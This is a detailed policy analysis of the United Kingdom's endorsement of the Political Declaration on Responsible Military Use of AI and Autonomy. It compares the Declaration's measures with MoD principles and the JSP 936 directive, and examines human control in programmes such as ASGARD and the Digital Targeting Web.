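# The United Kingdom's endorsement of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy

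## What the UK endorsed in November 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a two-page international statement on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. The United States wrote the first draft and gathered support for it. The Declaration has no legal force, but a government that publicly endorses it makes a political promise and becomes an "endorsing state". The United Kingdom was among the first endorsing states, which Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, announced in London on 1 November 2023.

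The Declaration covers "military AI capabilities", a term much wider than weapons. In their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) apply the term to decision aids for commanders, software that combines intelligence data, and systems for recruitment, promotion and payroll. The commentary is useful because Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration. However, he and Jenks wrote it to promote the Declaration, and other endorsing states need not share their reading.

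The Declaration defines AI and autonomy loosely. AI is the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or generating recommendations. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. The text refers repeatedly to international humanitarian law, which limits how belligerents fight. Among other things, this law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians.

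### From The Hague to London

Governments had discussed military AI for years before 2023, but mostly in terms of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A group of governmental experts that decides by consensus held the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, the United States opposed one, and the group could not agree even on a definition of the weapons. The UK's position was close to the American one. In May 2023 it joined the US and five other states in proposing draft articles that spelled out what existing humanitarian law requires of autonomous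 weapons, but the group did not adopt them.

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, where representatives of 57 governments agreed a general call to action. On the second day, the US State Department separately published the first version of the Declaration. Its twelve practices largely carried over existing Pentagon and NATO principles. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, points out that no other state publicly signed the February text, and according to the American Journal note, it still had no endorsers on 30 October.

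Two days later Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London. She had come to Britain for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit, which she would attend the next day. According to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she announced that 30 countries had joined the American commitment on military AI.

Published figures for this first group range from 30 to 32. One version of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), preserved by the American Presidency Project, lists 30 nations joining the United States. Another version, in the Biden administration's online archive and apparently the later of the two, adds Canada, making 31. Counting the United States itself makes 32, the number Steene and Jenks give. The UK appears on both White House lists.

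AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, dates the final text to 9 November, eight days after the White House had named the UK as an endorser. Presumably the governments had settled the wording before they were named, and 9 November is only the date it was published. But neither the speech nor the fact sheet reproduces the revised text, so this is an inference.

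The State Department formally launched the Declaration's implementation on 13 November, according to an article from the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. The launch statement, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), lists 45 states besides the US, again including the UK. The fourteen additions included the Netherlands and South Korea, which organised the February summit. China did not join, Wang reported at the time in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

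The number of endorsing states kept rising over the winter. Michael Horowitz, then a senior Pentagon policy official, put it at 51, including the United States, in DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024), published on 9 January. Later that month, Kahn's *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024) gave 49, probably from an older list. The number was 54 by the endorsing states' first meeting on 19 March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

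All this evidence for the UK's endorsement is American. No British announcement from that November has been found, though the government may have made one. The UK's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* cites the AI Safety Summit and the UK's 2022 defence AI policy but does not mention the Declaration.

### Ten measures and six commitments

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduced in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has ten measures, lettered A to J. Under Measure A, the general one, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt and implement the principles that follow.

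Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" so that their forces use military AI consistently with their legal obligations, above all under humanitarian law. Steene and Jenks suggest that legal training and channels for reporting violations would also count as appropriate steps. Beyond compliance, states should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians better.

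Under measure C, senior officials should oversee capabilities with high-consequence applications, including weapons. Steene and Jenks note that this covers development and deployment but not use, which they assign to measures B, E and G. As an example of good practice, they cite the Pentagon's rule that most autonomous weapons must pass senior review before formal development and again before fielding. A state could therefore satisfy measure C and still leave decisions about individual uses in combat to much lower-ranking officers.

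Measure D says states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, and Measure E says relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care. The word "unintended" matters because an armed force may want some bias. Steene and Jenks imagine software that screens officers for promotion and deliberately favours those with language skills. They defend "minimise" by arguing that nobody can eliminate unintended bias.

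Under Measure F, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system should be transparent to, and auditable by, a state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks read this as giving nobody outside the defence establishment a right to examine them. Under Measure G, people who use a system or approve its use should be trained to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can judge a particular use in its context and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with its recommendations by reflex. For an aid that proposes targets to a human officer, this may be the most important of the ten measures, because the officer's review is not a safeguard if every proposal is approved.

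Under Measure H, each capability should have explicit, well-defined uses. Under Measure I, states should rigorously test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses and throughout its life. A narrower stated use makes it easier to decide what a test must cover. If a system keeps learning in service, states should check, for example by monitoring, that its critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks would scale the rigour of testing to the damage a failure could do, so a missile would be tested much more rigorously than a payroll program.

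Under Measure J, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to respond when a system misbehaves, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

All ten measures say what states "should" do. The six commitments that follow say what endorsing states "will" do, and they are the closest thing in the document to a test of conduct. Endorsing states will:

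- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI;
- make public their commitment to the Declaration and "release appropriate information" on how they are implementing the measures;
- support other appropriate efforts to ensure that military AI is used responsibly and lawfully;
- continue discussions with one another;
- promote effective implementation, and refine or add to the measures;
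- engage the rest of the international community.

The first two commitments bear most directly on the UK. The first, implementation, concerns internal rules and what happens in programmes. The second concerns what outsiders can learn about either. The text sets no deadline or format for a report and names no body to receive one. It also does not define "appropriate", so each government decides how much to release.

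### What changed between the draft and the final text

The February draft had twelve practices and the final text has ten measures. Kahn describes the revision as a consolidation, but a comparison with the list in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives a simpler account, in which ten practices were reworded, one moved and one disappeared. Depp writes that the negotiators abandoned the practice that moved, a promise of continued discussion, but it reappears among the six commitments without the draft's sentence on how to apply the practices to exports of military AI.

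The deleted practice concerned nuclear weapons. It called for states to keep humans involved in, and in control of, every step "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use them. Depp attributes the deletion to many signatories' reluctance to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons, because they felt that doing so would legitimise the weapons. On that account, they objected to any mention of nuclear weapons, and nobody was defending automated launch decisions.

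The deletion changed little in UK policy. Depp quotes a joint statement in which Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control in almost the same words. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) records that the three countries submitted a working paper on responsible nuclear practices to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's nuclear commitment therefore exists outside the Declaration, but the deletion lost a chance to bind more governments to it.

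Several of the smaller edits strengthened the text. Depp lists three: the November version calls for "proactive" rather than "deliberate" steps against bias, adds transparency to defence personnel alongside auditability, and mentions automation bias for the first time. The second commitment, which covers releasing information on implementation, may be a fourth. Inside Unmanned Systems' summary of the February undertakings lists publicly committing to the principles, using them and promoting them, but not releasing such information.

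Other edits weakened the text, so Depp's judgement that the changes apart from the nuclear clause were either improvements or exceedingly minor seems too generous. In the February version, personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", but the final measure E drops the reference to human judgment. States were to design their systems so that operators could disengage or deactivate them, whereas measure J mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. States were also to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles, but measure A omits "publish".

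The opening paragraph of the final text still places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", and measure G still refers to context-informed judgments. But no measure sets a level of human involvement in the use of a weapon. Any such standard for British weapons has to come from British policy or humanitarian law.

### A political promise and its critics

The Declaration is "non-legally binding". As Steene and Jenks put it, it neither alters the existing legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. If the UK fielded a targeting aid without training its operators, it would break its commitment to the other endorsing states, but the Declaration would give no court a basis for a claim. If an operator then used the aid in an indiscriminate attack, that would violate humanitarian law, just as it would have before November 2023.

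Supporters see advantages in such a light agreement. One is speed, since the Declaration went from a lone American draft to 46 endorsing states in nine months, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2016, had produced only modest results. Another is scope. Kahn argues that autonomous weapons are only a fraction of military AI and that civilian agreements, such as the one from the UK's AI Safety Summit, exclude armed forces, so neither approach had covered most military uses. Supporters also value the range of endorsing states, from Singapore to Malawi. In a press report that the Center for a New American Security reposted as *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Kahn calls the measures common sense "that everyone would agree to" and sees them as a possible route to binding rules.

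That universal appeal is also a weakness. Depp, who supports the Declaration, warns that an agreement among the like-minded only writes down an existing norm. Harsher criticism came on the day of the February launch. Michael Klare's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published by the Arms Control Association, objected that any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "then violate them with impunity". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, complained in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the text permits such weapons "absent lines of acceptability". The coalition's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* urged Washington to join the states calling for a legally binding instrument. Both organisations were criticising the draft, but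 the final text meets neither objection, since it prohibits no weapon and provides for no inspection or verification.

Steene and Jenks, on the drafters' side, do not dispute this. They call the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step", and say endorsing states would build on it by meeting and sharing good practice. The United States defends the absence of a ban by arguing that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The UK agrees, and told the United Nations in 2024 that there is "no gap" in how that law applies to autonomy in weapons.

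Kahn defends the Declaration more fully by classing it as a confidence-building measure, like the Cold War arrangements that lowered the risk of accidental war. The comparison helps defend the lack of a ban, since the Washington–Moscow hotline banned nothing either, but it helps less on verification. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required advance notice of major troop movements, and other governments could see whether the notice came. The Declaration commits states to nothing so specific. Its closest equivalent is the promise to release appropriate information, so other states' confidence in an endorsing state depends largely on what that state chooses to publish.

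## How the Declaration matched UK policy and the rules that followed

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022, seventeen months before the UK endorsed the Declaration. The strategy set the MoD four objectives: to become "AI ready" by training staff, recruiting specialists and improving its data; to adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage; to strengthen the British companies and universities that work on defence AI; and to shape the development of AI worldwide to promote security, stability and democratic values. It was mostly a plan for using more AI sooner, and only the last objective overlaps much with the Declaration. Under that objective, the MoD promised to explore ways to build confidence and reduce the risks of military AI.

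The limits on that ambition are in a policy statement that accompanied the strategy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Its core is five ethical principles, which the MoD wrote after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. They apply to everything from weapons to back-office software:

- Human-centricity: the MoD must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including civilians and the targets of attacks.
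- Responsibility: humans must answer for what a system does and have clearly defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act in advance against unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

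The MoD also prefers principles to prohibitions because, it argues, early limits on AI would risk being arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a major system start with what it should achieve, and deal with electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use. The comparison works less well for weapons, where AI could choose targets, and the MoD does make an exception for them.

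### Human involvement in weapons

According to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". What this rules out depends on the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement", which the MoD applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or only set its operating parameters beforehand. The MoD decides case by case which kind of control is appropriate.

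The MoD gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. The ship may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react, so the MoD says constant supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". Such a defence is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but in British usage it is not "fully autonomous" as long as people have set suitable limits on what it can do.

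The pledge therefore excludes weapons with too little human involvement, and the MoD judges how much is enough. This is still a real commitment, because the MoD says that using a weapon without such involvement could not satisfy humanitarian law, and it reviews every new weapon for legality, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. But an outsider cannot tell from the policy alone whether a particular weapon has enough human involvement. The UK has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, and the MoD argues that states would struggle to agree on one and that technology could overtake it.

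### How JSP 936 works

The 2022 principles left out much of the detail about who had to do what. The Ministry of Defence supplied it in November 2024 in an internal directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually known as JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication). The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance, decision aids, autonomous systems and language models used in personnel work. It excludes search engines, predictive text and office assistants whose output carries little risk.

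The MoD softened the directive's compulsory steps in a cover note. It called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

Each of the MoD's major organisations, such as the Army or the procurement agency, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's executive board must also send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the MoD's most senior civil servants.

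Project teams must take legal advice at the outset and identify their Senior Officer. The person in charge of a medium- or high-risk project must tell that officer about it. When a system passes from developers to an operational organisation, the Senior Officer there must understand and accept the risk. Senior Officers must also satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets UK policy before British forces use it. The equivalent check on British AI going to allies or export customers "should" be made "as far as possible" but is not mandatory, and the final Declaration is no stricter on exports.

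Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start, and another whenever a change in the project alters its risks. The team gives the project one of five risk ratings, based on how bad an outcome could be and how likely it is. The organisation can approve projects rated minor or moderate, and may delegate that decision. Projects rated major require department-level oversight, for example by the committees that approve military requirements and investments. Projects rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

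These ratings measure residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. A tool that proposes targets could do great damage and still be rated moderate, because its designers expect a human reviewer to catch its errors. The Army could then approve it without asking head office. If reviewers accept whatever the tool proposes, the rating was too low. AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits special attention under the directive, but teams apparently must refer it to the MoD's central AI policy unit only when its rating is high enough.

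The evidence has to build up over a system's life. The MoD accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, so it relies on testing. Much of the testing is about the "operational design domain", the conditions the designers built the system for. The team must define those conditions, analyse hazards, record where its data came from and keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. Each model must come with a record of its assumptions and known errors.

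Testers must cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. After an update they must check old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model lose abilities. In service, users must monitor the system's performance and whether conditions still match those it was built for. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert "should" make additional checks on its output. These checks are only recommended, though they matter a great deal for targeting aids.

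All this is in Part 1 of the directive, including who must approve a severe risk. Part 2, which contains the guidance and the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, has not been published, so the public cannot see what makes a risk severe. *Supporting Resources*, a page from an ethics training tool made with the MoD's research laboratory, notes that the public cannot currently see Part 2, "although this may change in the future". *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same tool, mentions some of its contents, including a method for identifying the people a system affects and one-page question sheets on the five principles.

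In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the MoD's technical hub, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* with practical guidance to accompany JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon recommends it to suppliers as an important indication of how the MoD expects them to design AI and provide evidence for it.

### The measures side by side

Each of the Declaration's ten measures has a British counterpart. The table's second column draws on *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and the third on JSP 936. The last row covers the commitment to release information, which is not one of the ten measures.

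| The Declaration (2023) | UK policy (2022) | UK rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | Five ethical principles for all defence AI | Compulsory directive; a Senior Officer in each major organisation |
| B. Take legal steps; consider how AI could protect civilians | Legal review of new weapons; attention to effects on civilians | Legal advice from the start; assessment of effects on each affected group |
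| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Second Permanent Secretary oversees the ethical framework | Level of approval rises with residual risk |
| D. Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive mitigation of unexpected or unintended bias | Compulsory analysis of data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias |
| E. Appropriate care by personnel | Clear human responsibility at every stage | Identified people responsible for each contributing factor |
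| F. Transparency to defence personnel, who can audit the system | Audit of systems or their outputs, to satisfy those accountable | Records of data sources, assumptions and known errors |
| G. Training, including against automation bias | Suitably trained and competent staff | Training and supervision until competent; attention to how far users trust a system |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | Strict criteria for new systems and new contexts | Clearly defined operating context |
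| I. Rigorous testing throughout life | Regular testing, particularly as systems learn | Tests within and beyond the design conditions, after updates and in service |
| J. Safeguards, such as deactivation | Safeguards and performance thresholds throughout life | Analysis of failures; withdrawal of misbehaving systems |
| Release appropriate information on implementation | As much transparency as national security allows | Evidence communicated "appropriately"; yearly statements stay within the MoD's reporting chain |

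Some matches are very close. The final text's switch to "proactive" steps on bias brought the Declaration nearer to the British wording of 2022. That may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence of who proposed the change.

British policy matches measures C and G less closely. Measure C calls for senior oversight of applications with high consequences, whereas the British rule bases it on the risk that remains after mitigation, so the same weapon can meet one test and not the other. A service's own leadership may well count as senior, since the Declaration does not define the word. Measure G refers to "automation bias", a term that neither British document uses. JSP 936 does cover the problem, since it says users' training should teach them a system's limits so that they can "calibrate their trust" in it.

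British policy goes further than the Declaration on weapons by making human involvement in the use of force a condition of having the weapon at all. The Declaration sets no standard for such involvement. JSP 936 makes this involvement easier to check, at least inside the MoD, because it requires each project to set out, for every agreed context of use, where people exercise control and who is accountable, and to look again when the context changes.

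UK policy also goes further on nuclear weapons, which the final Declaration leaves out. In the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the MoD promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That promise covers who makes the decision, but leaves room for AI in the systems that inform it.

The Declaration goes only a little further than British policy on releasing information. The MoD had already promised in 2022 to be "outward-facing", and JSP 936 requires teams to communicate evidence of ethical use as transparently as security allows. The Declaration adds a specific subject, how the state is implementing the measures, and an audience of other governments. No British rule requires anyone to publish such an account. The yearly assurance statements, which would be an obvious source for one, go to the Second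 Permanent Secretary.

### Whether the endorsement changed UK policy

The endorsement looks much more like a restatement of British policy than a change to it. The 2022 documents came out eight months before even the first American draft and already contained most of what the Declaration asks for. JSP 936, which turned broad principles into orders, came a year after the endorsement, so it could in theory be a result of it. But the MoD had planned for this step in 2022, when it wrote that effective implementation would be critical and that each major organisation would have an accountable officer for AI ethics, the role the Senior Officers now fill.

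JSP 936 does not mention the Declaration in its text or its 13 references. When the Ministry of Defence discusses agreement with allies, it cites NATO's principles for responsible AI, which it calls "closely aligned with and complementary to" its own. The ministry also explains the directive partly by "events in 2023", meaning rapid advances in AI rather than diplomacy.

The 2022 policy is enough to explain every major part of JSP 936, and no public evidence suggests that the UK adopted any rule because it had endorsed the Declaration. The Declaration may still have had some influence, since officials could have had it in mind without citing it, and the published version of JSP 936 omits direct references to wider internal policy.

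The endorsement did add a commitment to other endorsing states, outside the MoD's own rules. Before November 2023, the MoD could have weakened its principles and answered only to Parliament and the public. Afterwards, it would also have broken that commitment, at least where the principles overlap with the Declaration's measures. The commitment gives little protection to the standard for human involvement in weapons, because no measure contains it.

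### How the rules are working

The main public evidence is *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's own summary of the first assurance statements. The ministry published it on 3 October 2025, eleven months after the directive. By then, 17 organisations had nominated a Senior Officer. They included the Army, the Royal Navy, the UK Hydrographic Office and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads.

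The report's overall judgement is that responsible AI in the MoD is "at a formative stage", and it gives no maturity ratings for individual organisations. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most understood fairly well what AI they had. A minority said they were not yet using AI. Some had built the directive into their existing checks, and several were setting up groups to track systems as they moved from research into operational use.

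The biggest problem, reported in every statement, was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This is serious because JSP 936 depends heavily on judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a test was realistic or a safeguard will work, and a Senior Officer without expert support can do little more than confirm that the paperwork exists. Organisations also reported inconsistent contract terms and suppliers of uneven ability, and the MoD acknowledged that it had not finished turning its high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems.

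The report's favourable claims are harder to assess. The MoD concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but it does not say how many systems it has, how many received each risk rating, or whether anyone refused or halted a project. The report summarises the statements without reproducing them. Its closing summary refers to the report's recommendations, but the published text does not list them.

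*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), an outside study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reaches a compatible view by a different method, a structured interpretive review of the requirements in Part 1 of JSP 936 to find those that would be difficult to apply. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, interaction between people and AI, and ethical considerations. They regard the directive as a sound foundation that needs better methods, fuller guidance and more capable organisations. Because they studied the text of the rules rather than projects under way, their findings show where teams are likely to struggle but provide little evidence of how often they do.

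The directive requires confidence in a system to be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", but the MoD provides no scale of dependability and leaves each risk owner to judge whether the evidence is good enough. This is defensible, because a single threshold could hardly suit both a logistics planner and a missile. However, two organisations could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results and both comply with the directive.

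Buying AI from companies makes this harder because the supplier may hold much of the evidence. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside must meet the same standards as the MoD's own. Contracts may not yet ensure this. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have sped up procurement without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI. It recommends that the MoD redesign its contracts and become a better-informed customer.

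JSP 936 requires documents and images made with the help of AI to be labelled as such, but even this simple rule can be hard to verify. A freedom of information request revealed that the MoD does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This may not breach the directive, which exempts low-risk office tools and makes their users responsible for checking the output. But some policy documents are surely not low-risk, and without a central record the MoD would find it hard to tell whether the staff who write them are following the rule.

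*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already requires testing, so the case for reform on that point must be that an internal order is too weak, because teams can treat it as a goal when they cannot yet meet it.

The Ministry of Defence (MoD)'s *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 the head of its AI policy unit told outside advisers that the 2022 approach needed refreshing, given the arrival of ChatGPT and the government's new defence review. The advisers wanted the new version to cover AI agents and cyber security, and to give people practical ways to disagree with a machine. JSP 936 was also due for review by November 2026, because the MoD had promised to review it at least every two years. As of early December 2026, no later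 edition of the 2022 approach or JSP 936 appears to be public.

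## AI targeting programmes and the test of human control

A month after the UK endorsed the Declaration, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee asked whether British policy on human control was clear enough to apply. One of the main complaints in its report, *Proceed with Caution* (1 December 2023), was that the government had no official definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The dispute over definitions

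The committee proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would make some of those decisions itself, to varying degrees. The committee argued that the UK could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks without a working definition. It saw no good reason why the UK could not write a flexible definition that was not tied to any one technology, as other states and organisations had done.

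The government refused to adopt an official definition in February 2024. According to the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it feared that others would treat any such definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that adversaries would use the treaty to hold Britain back while ignoring it themselves. It also objected on technical grounds that the committee's definitions depended on what a system could do at one stage of its life, whatever controls people had placed on it. A ban might therefore cover a weapon that could act autonomously even if its owners never allowed it to.

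The technical objection has some force against a ban, but a definition need not lead to one. Neither reason answers the complaint that outsiders cannot test the policy without a definition. The pledge that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons is an example. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, published in late May 2026, quotes Al Carns, then armed forces minister, describing existing British weapons in which "missile systems can fly forward and identify targets and strike them". That sounds very like a fully autonomous weapon under the committee's definition, though not necessarily under the government's.

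Despite the refusal, the government accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that operators need proper training before they use autonomous weapons. It was considering a separate trade of "AI-enabled military operator", with licences and regular recertification. It also said that a weapon would need a new legal review if an update materially changed it.

### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

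The MoD announced ASGARD, the Army's AI targeting project, in October 2024, according to *Killing By Code*, a briefing by Drone Wars UK, a British group critical of armed drones. The MoD described the project's purpose as "rapid targeting and decision-support to personnel". By that description, the software helps find targets and people decide whether to attack them.

The Digital Targeting Web is much bigger and covers all the services. The MoD announced it in May 2025 and set it out in the Strategic Defence Review the following month. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems. It is meant to link "sensors", such as satellites, drones and soldiers, with "deciders", who choose what to attack, and "effectors", which include missiles and jamming equipment. Rozouvan, in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that the Army tried it out as part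 of ASGARD in Exercise Arrcade Strike in May 2026, which involved hundreds of soldiers.

The most detailed independent account is *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Based on that account, an attack through the web might begin when a satellite or radio receiver detects a possible target, such as the signals of an enemy headquarters. Software would send a drone for a closer look, then match the target with a suitable weapon. Someone would approve the attack, the weapon would strike, and sensors would check the result.

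The approval step is uncertain. Tollast and colleagues say the structure of these workflows remains unclear, and they describe one possible version without a human decision. In it, a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. A gun crew might still fire the shell, but nobody would have checked the target first.

British targeting rules set out who may authorise an attack, and ministers reserve some very sensitive decisions. However, the web is partly meant to increase "dynamic" targeting, in which forces attack targets that emerge during operations, often with less than a day's preparation, whereas "deliberate" targeting can take weeks. The Army wants a single brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, which might present thousands of possible targets. In a war on that scale, Tollast and colleagues expect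 authority for most strikes to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders; the "decider" could therefore be a fairly junior officer with very little time.

### Costs, contracts and dates

The UK Government first put the cost of the web at more than £1 billion. In June 2026 its four-year plan, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), gave a figure of £1.8 billion. Rozouvan calls this additional money, but the plan's summary calls it an investment, so adding the two figures might count some of the money twice.

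The plan also includes over £5 billion for "autonomous systems". The UK Government had earlier promised more than £4 billion in *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, a press release about the Strategic Defence Review. The new total includes £1.5 billion for uncrewed vessels and the ships networked with them, and £1.6 billion for Army drones and ASGARD together. The public summary does not split the £1.6 billion, so ASGARD's own cost is unknown.

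The £5 billion is a poor measure of spending on autonomy. The plan's foreword calls it an investment in "uncrewed systems", and the defence secretary said in the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement* that it would pay for strike, protector and surveillance drones. A drone flown by a remote pilot is uncrewed but not necessarily autonomous. The Lords committee had asked for annual figures on defence AI spending, and the government replied that AI was usually embedded in larger systems and hard to cost separately. That is a fair point, but it leaves Parliament unable to see how much is spent on machines that help choose targets. The MoD must now report to Parliament each year on delivery of the plan, starting by July 2027.

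Less information is available about suppliers. Drone Wars UK has listed companies working on British military AI, including small specialist firms. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a RUSI paper by Noah Sylvia published on 3 November 2026, recommends clearer signals to industry about funding and demand, and less reliance on informal relationships.

The government promised a first usable version of the Digital Targeting Web in 2026 and delivery in 2027, with the full vision planned for 2030. As of early December 2026, no public confirmation has been found that the first version is in service. Sylvia finds "strong foundations" but gaps in implementation, and calls for the MoD to publish the web's technical architecture and give its leaders more authority. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* warns that without overall measurable objectives, the MoD may be able to show only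 that its forces are more integrated than before.

### "Automation by default, human by exception"

In March 2026 the MoD's Defence Targeting Enterprise prepared slides for an industry day on the web. Tollast and colleagues quote two of the strategic principles on the slides: "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it".

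A summary of a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report of 13 November 2026 gives the first principle as "autonomous by default", but Tollast and colleagues, who cite the slides themselves, give the word as "automation". Automation could mean only that software moves data, directs drones and fills in forms, tasks that now occupy large staffs. It could also mean that a strike goes ahead without a person's involvement unless something unusual happens. The second meaning would be very hard to reconcile with the 2022 policy on human involvement, unless setting the limits in advance counted as enough involvement.

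It is unclear from the slides which reading is right. They set out aims for a system still in development and are not evidence that British forces have attacked anything without a person's approval. But they were addressed to the companies that may build the system, and a company that took the principle literally might design the system so that it rarely stops for a human check.

RUSI mainly criticises the second principle. Tollast and colleagues write that it "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", because legal reviews and technical checks add steps and therefore time. They compare expecting safeguards to speed up targeting with expecting friction to speed up a moving object. The comparison is a little too strong, because an automatic check against a list of protected sites could well be faster than today's manual one, and the MoD may have meant only that. The words "not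 constrain it" are harder to defend, since a legal review is of little use if it cannot delay or stop an attack.

The paper also reports that some practitioners doubted the need for such rigorous safeguards because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. Its authors do not oppose the programme. Four technology and defence companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the research, and the paper accepts that machines could take over much of the analysis. In theory, more data on each target could also mean fewer mistaken attacks and better estimates of civilian harm.

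### The official case and its critics

The official case for the web begins with the threat from Russia. According to the Defence Investment Plan, NATO warns that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance by the end of the decade, and the war in Ukraine shows how quickly technology is changing combat. Forces that act too slowly on what their sensors detect will lose targets and may lose the battle. MoD policy officials told Tollast and colleagues that they wanted to increase the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality".

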